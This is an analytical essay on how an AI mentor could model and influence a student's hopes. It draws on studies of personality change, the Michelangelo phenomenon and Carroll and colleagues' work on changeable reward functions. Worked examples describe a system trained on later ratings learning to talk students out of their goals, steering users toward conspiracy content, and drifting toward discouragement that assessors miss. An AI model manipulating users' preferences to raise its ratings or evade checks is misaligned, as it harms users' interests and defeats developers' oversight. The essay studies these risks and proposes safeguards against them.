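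Such disagreements seem to be common. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* found that, with very few exceptions, the effects of life events appeared either in people's own ratings or in ratings by people who knew them, but not in both. So if Jane says she has changed and her friends disagree, the mentor shouldn't assume that she is fooling herself.

PEACH is a good model for checking from outside whether someone has changed. A mentor could copy its method of choosing a goal at the start, having the same observers rate the person repeatedly, and following up after the help has ended. The mentor should also ask the observers about several possible changes without telling them which one it expects.

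But the researchers took each participant's chosen goal as given. Suppose a mentor wrongly recorded that Brad hoped to love music and spent a year pushing him towards it. If the mentor succeeded, Brad's friends could truthfully report that he had changed, and the mentor would wrongly take their reports as evidence that its record was correct.

### Progress and the placebo problem

Measuring progress has the same weakness, because the mentor has to choose a goal first. Starting in September, it could measure each month how long Jane can listen to a slow movement without a treat. If she doesn't improve, either the help isn't working or she isn't trying. If she improves, the mentor may conclude that it understood her.

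*Can personality be deliberately changed?* gives a reason to doubt this conclusion. The study randomly assigned 3,434 adults to an eight-week online training in a character strength of their choice, to a placebo programme or to a waiting list. The training raised the chosen strength more than the placebo did on measures of people's current states, but both groups reported similar gains in the lasting trait. Compared with the waiting list, both groups also reported similar increases in extraversion and agreeableness and similar decreases in neuroticism. Friends and other informants saw no difference between the three groups in how much people's strengths had changed as traits.

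So part of the benefit may have come simply from doing a structured programme. PEACH had no placebo group, so we can't tell how much of its effect came from the content of the coaching. Similarly, Jane might improve because she has a fixed hour for music every Wednesday, whether or not the mentor understands why she wants it.

A developer could test the user models by swapping them. For a month, half of the students would get help based on their own user model, and the other half would get help based on a classmate's. If both halves made equal progress towards the goals they had chosen, using a student's own model would have made no measurable difference to that progress.

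The swap would have to be between students whose models recommend different things, or equal progress would be unsurprising. Some students would get worse help for a month, so they should agree to this beforehand, and the developer should leave out anyone with an exam coming up. Students might do better with their own models only because those models contain more accurate facts about their habits and timetables, rather than about their hopes. To rule this out, the developer could leave those facts in place and swap only the entry about the hope.

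### Answers that change from one day to the next

All of these checks become harder if a person's answers vary for no lasting reason. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often this happens with moral judgements. They asked participants to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and years of life the transplant would add.

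The researchers recruited 1,410 people for five sessions, with up to three days between sessions, and analysed the 404 who gave valid responses in at least three. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients so that people wouldn't remember these pairs.

When a pair was repeated, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured one patient. The upper figure suggests less consistency than it seems to, because someone who answered the same question six times by tossing a coin would depart from their more common answer only about 34% of the time. Whichever answer came up more often would count as their usual one.

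This variation limits how well any model can score. If Jane gives her usual answer to a difficult question 80% of the time, a model that always predicts her usual answer will still be wrong 20% of the time. A score of 78% would be excellent on such questions, but poor on questions where she gives her usual answer 94% of the time. A developer therefore needs to know how consistent she is to judge the model's score.

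Random variation in a person's answers also makes change hard to detect. If Jane answers the same question twice, and each answer is her usual one with probability 0.8, the two answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. They differ 32% of the time even though nothing about her has changed.

The mentor can deal with part of this by repeating some questions within a session, as Keswani and colleagues did. Suppose Jane's answers to the same questions differ 32% of the time within one October afternoon, and also 32% of the time between October and January. Then the mentor has no evidence that she has changed since October. If the second figure were 60%, the mentor would need to explain the extra disagreement.

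Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each participant's answers in each session. A participant's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Roughly 153 participants were less consistent than the typical participant in both their answers and their fitted models, while 147 were more consistent in both. When the researchers trained a separate neural network on each person's choices, the average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the less consistent group than for the more consistent one.

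Some of the instability may reflect real thinking. People were less consistent on pairs they found harder, and so were people who considered more features. Others came to rely on fewer features over the sessions, either because they were getting tired or, perhaps, because they had worked out what mattered most to them. A mentor should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow changes that reflect what matters to the person, but the choices looked the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why somebody changed, and also need to collect people's reasons.

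These were hypothetical decisions about strangers, made over at most two weeks, so the percentages may not apply to a student's feelings about music. The people who returned for several sessions may also have been more careful than those who dropped out. Over a year, Jane would have more time to change, for both good and bad reasons. If she chose the slow movement in October and the exam questions in January, she might have lost interest in music, slept badly, or picked up the mentor's habit of talking about exams.

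## When the mentor changes the person it is modelling

By January, Jane has been talking to the mentor for four months, and what she says and chooses may partly reflect its influence. A natural final check is to ask her in June whether she is glad of the help. If she is, that is later endorsement, which means approving of a change, or of the help that led to it, after the change has happened.

On Callard's view, the standard comes from the music lover Jane was trying to become. But the Jane who answers in June may have become someone else, and the mentor will have had nine months to influence her.

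### Earning approval by shrinking the hope

Suppose a developer trains the mentor on a single rating from 0 to 10, which students give in June for how well it served them. All the numbers in this example are invented. The mentor can deal with Jane in two ways.

The mentor can try to help her come to love music. This works 40% of the time, and she then rates the outcome 9. Otherwise she rates it 5, because she has spent a year on music without coming to love it. The average rating is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6.

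Or the mentor can talk her out of her hope. It reminds her how busy she is, agrees warmly whenever she praises a podcast, and mentions that plenty of happy people never listen to a quartet. By June she no longer cares about music, and she rates the mentor an 8 because it made her year easier.

Replies that shrink a student's hope lead to higher ratings in June, 8 rather than 6.6, so training on thousands of students teaches the system to give such replies. This can happen without the developer intending it or the system planning to manipulate anyone. Jane's 8 is sincere, so a check for dishonest answers would find nothing.

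Better teaching would fix this only if helping worked more than 75% of the time, because the average rating for helping is 5 + 4p, where p is the probability that it works, and that has to exceed 8. A mentor trained this way would help the students who were likely to succeed anyway and discourage the rest.

Jane in September would have scored the same outcomes differently. She might give 10 to loving music, 5 to trying and failing, and 1 to no longer caring. Helping her would then average 7, and talking her out of it would score 1. The two Janes disagree about which policy is better, so the developer has to decide whose scores to use.

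### A framework for rewards that change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues examine this decision in general in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their main example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and help her order fast food. It isn't obvious whether the assistant should follow her earlier instructions or her new ones.

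Alice's case gets worse if developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified.

The usual model of an AI system's decisions has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

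- a set of states s, such as which week of term it is and what Jane has listened to;
- a set of cognitive states θ, which cover anything that affects how she judges events, including her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences;
- a set of actions a, such as suggesting a concert or a podcast;
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that an action leads to a new state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′;
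- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state, so that two Janes can score the same event differently.

The fourth part lets the mentor's action change θ, and with it the reward function used to score later actions. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Jane's case is normatively ambiguous because Jane in September wants the mentor to help, while the Jane who is content listening to podcasts would rather it had left her alone.

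A developer could add up the scores over H steps in several ways. Three of them differ only in the subscript:

- real-time reward: Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where the Jane of each moment scores that moment;
- final reward: Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where the Jane at the end scores the whole year;
- initial reward: Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where the Jane at the start scores the whole year.

Final reward expresses later endorsement as a formula, and Carroll and colleagues say that it places no limits on how a system may influence people. They liken the usual way of training chatbots to it because people rate a reply after reading it. The training therefore also rewards flattery or a confident tone if it changes a rater's mind.

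Real-time reward can still favour changing a person's preferences, though it seems safer because it scores each action by the preferences Jane has at the time. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. The first such action scores −100 because Bob hates it. After that he likes it, so each further action scores +100, and the total is positive after three actions.

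Whether influencing a person earns the system higher total ratings can therefore depend on how far ahead its developer trains it to look. Suppose that Jane rates the mentor monthly, and that discouraging her annoys her at first, so she gives it a 3 for each of the first two months and an 8 every month after that. Helping her still averages 6.6 a month. After seven months, helping is slightly ahead, with a total of 46.2 against 46, but after eight months discouraging her leads by 54 to 52.8. A system that looked ahead only to the end of a four-month term would help her, while one that looked ahead a year would discourage her.

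Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. A system that maximises real-time reward and looks far enough ahead will bring the change about if the long-run average reward after it is higher than any the system could get without it. Looking only one step ahead isn't safe either. Clickbait gets the next click but loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system will keep choosing it.

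They compare eight notions of alignment in all. The last column of this table applies each one to Jane.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong for Jane |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | A few discouraging months pay for themselves later |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, about the whole year | The mentor talks her out of the hope and she approves |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start, about the whole year | The mentor keeps pushing quartets after she has good reason to stop |
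| Natural shifts reward | That of the Janes who would have existed without the mentor | If she would have given up alone by March, the mentor serves someone who has given up |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the mentor must leave her preferences to develop as they would have without it | The mentor may not help her come to love music |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, about the next step only | The mentor gives her the summary she wants tonight |
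| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers consider correct | The designers have to decide who Jane should become |
| ParetoUD | Every Jane who could come about, each comparing the mentor's help with no help | One possible Jane who would have preferred no help can veto it |

Carroll and colleagues themselves propose the last of these, ParetoUD. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if every reward function the person could come to have scores it at least as high as doing nothing. Among such policies, ParetoUD picks one that can't be improved for one possible self without making it worse for another. It would let the mentor remind Jane about an essay deadline, since every possible Jane wants to pass. It would probably forbid a year of slow movements, because a Jane who ended up bored by them would rather have spent the evenings on something else. In Bob's case, it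 allows only doing nothing.

So the notions either allow influence that Jane wouldn't have wanted or rule out most of what a mentor is for. Carroll and colleagues chose toy examples to show that each notion can fail, and they don't estimate how often a real system would behave this way. They also assume that the observer already knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how actions change them. Even a developer who had worked out how to infer what people want would therefore still have to decide whose judgement to use.

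Suppose we keep the numbers from Bob's case but change the story, so that the action is playing Jane a quartet, which she hates at first and later loves. Most people would now welcome the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not be enough to identify the right notion of alignment.

Jane's hope is hard to express in the framework. Each reward function scores actions and events, but none directly scores a change from one reward function to another, which is the kind of change Jane hopes for. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the restriction to selves that the person could actually reach. If Jane can never come to love quartets, the self she is working towards doesn't appear in the model.

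### Why the first statement isn't enough either

A developer who distrusts the June rating could hold the mentor to what Jane said in September, so that it gains nothing by talking her out of her hope. But in November she might sing in a friend's choir and realise that choral music is what she wanted. Or she might think about her mother and decide that she had wanted music mostly out of duty. Under the September scores, the second change is a failure and the first may be one too, so the mentor would keep bringing her back to quartets.

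Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a therapy chatbot learns its user Charlie's initial values and then maximises them. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

In another case, adapted from Derek Parfit, a character also named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that maximises his initial reward persuades him to become one and then keeps him at it, although he now dislikes the life.

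Asking again every month doesn't fully solve this. If the mentor has already changed what Jane wants, she will sincerely tell it to carry on.

Averaging the September and June scores, as in Pettigrew's weighting of selves, would favour helping Jane in this example, by 6.8 to 4.5. But if she gives up music and is content, the average is 4.5 whether the mentor wore her down or she thought it over and changed her mind. Both scores depend on the outcome, so telling these two cases apart requires knowing how she reached it.

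### What couples show about influence

People have always influenced what those close to them become. In *Close partner as sculptor of the ideal self* (1999), Drigotas, Rusbult and co-authors named one form of this the Michelangelo phenomenon, after Michelangelo's description of sculpting as releasing a figure already in the stone. The researchers say a partner affirms someone by seeing her as the person she would ideally like to be and treating her accordingly. This affirmation appears to move her towards that ideal. Their four studies found strong associations between how affirming people thought their partners were and how far they had moved towards their ideal selves.

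The review *The Michelangelo Phenomenon* (Rusbult, Finkel and Kumashiro, 2009) describes several of the study designs. In one, a person and a friend each rated how affirming the person's dating partner was and how well the person was doing with their goals. People whose friends described the partner as affirming tended to report more progress.

In another study, people rated 25 attributes, such as warm or talkative, on whether each was desirable for someone of their age and sex, whether it belonged to their own ideal self, and whether their partner encouraged it. Encouragement that matched the person's own ideal predicted movement towards that ideal. Encouragement of generally desirable qualities added nothing to the prediction. If this carries over to mentors, a mentor needs to know what Jane hopes for and can't rely on a default wish for everyone to flourish.

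The researchers also filmed married couples discussing a goal that mattered to each partner's ideal self. Trained coders rated how affirming each partner was, for example whether they helped clarify a plan or criticised the goal. Four months later, people whose partners had been more affirming were more likely to say they had achieved their goals.

This last design is the strongest of the three, because outsiders rated the behaviour and the outcome came later. But the couples weren't randomly assigned to be affirming. A husband may encourage a plan because he can see it is going well. Confident people may both attract supportive partners and reach more of their goals. A friend mostly knows about somebody's relationship from what that person has told her, so the two friends' reports aren't fully independent.

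A recent replication shares this difficulty and has another that matters more for Jane. In *Sculpted by Love*, Gu, Kumashiro and Arriaga (2026) surveyed 452 people from 258 couples once. Participants saw nine pairs of circles, ranging from no overlap to complete overlap, in which one circle stood for the actual self and the other for the ideal self. They chose the pair that fitted them now and the pair that had fitted them before the relationship. Participants with more affirming partners reported more current overlap, after the researchers controlled for remembered overlap. Gu and colleagues state that such data can't establish what came first or what caused what.

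The circles can also move together because Jane's actual self comes closer to her ideal, or because her ideal shrinks to fit the person she already is. A mentor that talked her out of loving music would therefore score well on this measure.

Kumashiro, Coolsen and Quesenberry (2026), in *Personal Growth Through Products and Brands*, describe another Jane, who wants to be more creative. Her partner Jake suggests art classes and shows her work to friends. If she had met James instead, who thinks art is a waste of time, she might have given it up and even convinced herself that he was right. They expect the Jane who met James to feel that something is missing from her life. If she does, a later rating might pick it up, but the rating of 8 in the earlier example depends on the assumption that she doesn't.

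The same review warns of the opposite error, an AI system uncritically praising an unrealistic ideal to keep someone engaged. Affirmation seems to be associated with greater well-being even when people make little progress, so a mentor that kept telling Jane she had a wonderful ear might get good ratings while she learned nothing. The review extends research on couples to products only in theory, and it leaves open how AI systems affect people's growth in practice.

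A partner can also push someone toward the partner's own ideal, regardless of who she hopes to become. Rusbult and colleagues call this the Pygmalion phenomenon and report that it is associated with lower well-being for the person and the couple. A mentor would do this to Brad if it pushed him to love music because it thought everyone should, whether or not he hoped to.

More worryingly, a wrong user model can produce the evidence that confirms it. Kumashiro and colleagues recall a classic experiment in which men spoke to women by telephone. Men who believed that the woman was attractive drew more flirtatious behaviour from her, whether or not she was attractive. Similarly, a mentor that predicts Jane will lose interest may suggest fewer pieces, and this may cause the loss of interest it predicted.

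### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems will inevitably shape what their long-term users want, so developers should monitor and limit that influence. They want to go beyond ParetoUD, which they expect would often recommend doing nothing.

They divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Their model also separates what the system does from how designers set up the interaction, since a menu that always lists podcasts first could influence Jane whatever the mentor says. The system should try to improve her well-being within five constraints. The last column below shows whether each would stop the mentor from talking her out of her hope.

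| Constraint | What it requires | Would it protect Jane's hope? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers of her preferences shouldn't conflict too much over time | No. Without the hope, nothing conflicts with the podcasts |
| Reflective endorsement | She shouldn't be too dissatisfied when she looks back from the end | No. She gives the mentor an 8 |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where a baseline would have taken them | Yes, if the limit is tight and the baseline would have kept the hope alive |
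| Epistemic integrity | The system shouldn't increase factual errors that shape her preferences | Only if the mentor misleads her. "Most students like you don't get there" is true in this example |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open | Probably, while the mentor is still unsure |

Bounded influence does most of the work here. At each time t, it compares Jane's expected preferences under the mentor's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

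Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here d is some measure of distance. One limit applies to Δ(t) at every step and another to its sum over the whole period. The baseline can include help, and for education Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor. That is a better baseline for Jane, since a tutor would also try to change her.

Suppose we measure her interest in music from 0 to 10, and a tutor would bring it to 6 by June. A mentor that lowered it to 3 would be at a distance of 3 from the tutor, but so would an excellent mentor that raised it to 9. Limiting the distance to 2 would forbid both. Because the formula compares averages, a policy with an even chance of leaving her at 3 or 9 would have a distance of 0, even though it puts her hope at risk. A developer could account for that risk by comparing the full range of likely outcomes, but would still have to specify which direction is better.

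Kanwal and Tran leave the distance, the limits and the baseline for others to choose, and they don't claim that their five constraints are the only correct ones. They also accept that limiting influence can be wrong when someone's existing path involves something like addiction. Their proposal therefore lists what to measure and decide, but the judgement that Jane's hope is worth protecting has to come from somewhere else.

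### Norms for a mentor

That judgement could come from the mentor's role. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is unclear what matching a person's preferences means once those preferences change or conflict. It proposes holding an AI system to norms that suit its social role, so a general assistant would be held to the ideal of a good assistant. It also argues that the people the system affects should negotiate and agree on those norms.

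A norm, unlike the scores, can apply to how a change in a person came about. Suppose students, teachers and developers agreed that a music mentor may tell a student she is making little progress, but may not discourage her to protect its rating in case she fails. The mentor that talked Jane out of her hope in November would have broken this rule, and her score of 8 in June wouldn't excuse it. The same rule would let the mentor help her stop if she decided for herself that she had only been studying music for her mother.

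One difficulty is that an AI mentor has no settled role. A teacher may set Jane work she dislikes, while a therapist would explore why she dislikes it, and a friend might take her to a concert. People can agree on a norm against manipulation and still disagree about whether three reminders of how busy she is amount to manipulation. The mentor also can't work out from norms what Jane hopes for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cover many topics and say they aren't offering a decisive argument for any one thesis, so much of the detail remains to be worked out.

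### Four safeguards for Jane

Suppose Jane says in June that she is happy with podcasts and no longer cares about quartets. The mentor may have worn her down, or she may have thought about her mother and changed her mind. Four safeguards could help show which happened. They are design suggestions, and the evidence for them is indirect.

The first is a dated statement. In September, Jane writes down what she hopes for and what would be good and bad reasons to give it up. She might write, "I'd stop if I found I was only doing it for Mum. I wouldn't want to stop just because I was tired all winter." She keeps this where the mentor can't edit it, adds a few lines each month, and rereads everything before giving her rating in June. If her hope faded in the fortnight after the mentor began telling her how many students give up, she would have a reason to look at those conversations, though the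 timing could be a coincidence. Jane may also feel bound by her own words, so if she departs from them, the mentor should ask her about it rather than try to correct her.

Jane could also read and correct the user model. In November it might contain the entry "Interest in music fading, so suggest less listening." She could object to that while she still cared, and the mentor would have to change its plan. By June this safeguard is much weaker, because she would agree with an entry saying she was content with podcasts. Reading the model may also influence her. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that the way researchers ask people about their preferences helps shape those preferences, and a student who reads that her interest is fading may start to believe it. Jane should therefore write her own entry before seeing the mentor's.

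An assessor independent of the mentor, such as a music teacher whom the developer doesn't pay by results, could read the conversations alongside Jane's dated statements without seeing the June rating. Suppose the developer replaces the rating with 0 whenever the assessor finds that the mentor talked a student out of her hope. If the assessor catches a share q of such cases, the average rating for talking Jane out of her hope is 8 × (1 − q), which is below the 6.6 for helping her when q is above 17.5%. If the assessor also wrongly flags one in ten cases of honest help, the average for helping her drops to 5.94, and q has to be above about 26%.

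So even a fairly poor assessor could remove the incentive at first. But further training would then favour whatever kinds of discouragement the assessor tends to miss, and q would fall. The developer should keep some assessors' verdicts out of the training and use them only to check whether this is happening. Assessors can also have their own hopes for the person. Jane's mother would be the first to notice if Jane lost interest in the cello, but she might blame the mentor for a decision that was really Jane's.

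The last safeguard is a period without the mentor's help, and the mentor should start reducing its support before that period begins. Suppose the mentor is silent throughout February. If Jane still goes back to the slow movement, her interest doesn't depend on daily prompting. If she stops, she may have lost interest, or she may just miss having a fixed hour for music.

A silent month can't show what Jane would have been like without the mentor, because the mentor has already influenced her by February. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with what would have happened if the system had never acted. Nobody can observe that comparison for Jane, but a developer can estimate it for a group. Suppose 200 students say in September that they hope to love music, and the developer randomly gives half of them the mentor while the other half wait a year. If 55 of the 100 students without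 the mentor still have the hope in June, compared with 30 of the 100 with it, that would be strong evidence that the mentor makes students more likely to lose the hope, however highly they rate it.

The comparison would show less about Jane. With the mentor, 70 students lost the hope, but judging by the other group, about 45 would have lost it anyway. If the mentor never saved a hope that a student would otherwise have lost, the chance that Jane would have given hers up without the mentor is 45/70, or about 64%. To learn more about her case, someone would have to check her dated statements and what the mentor said to her in November.
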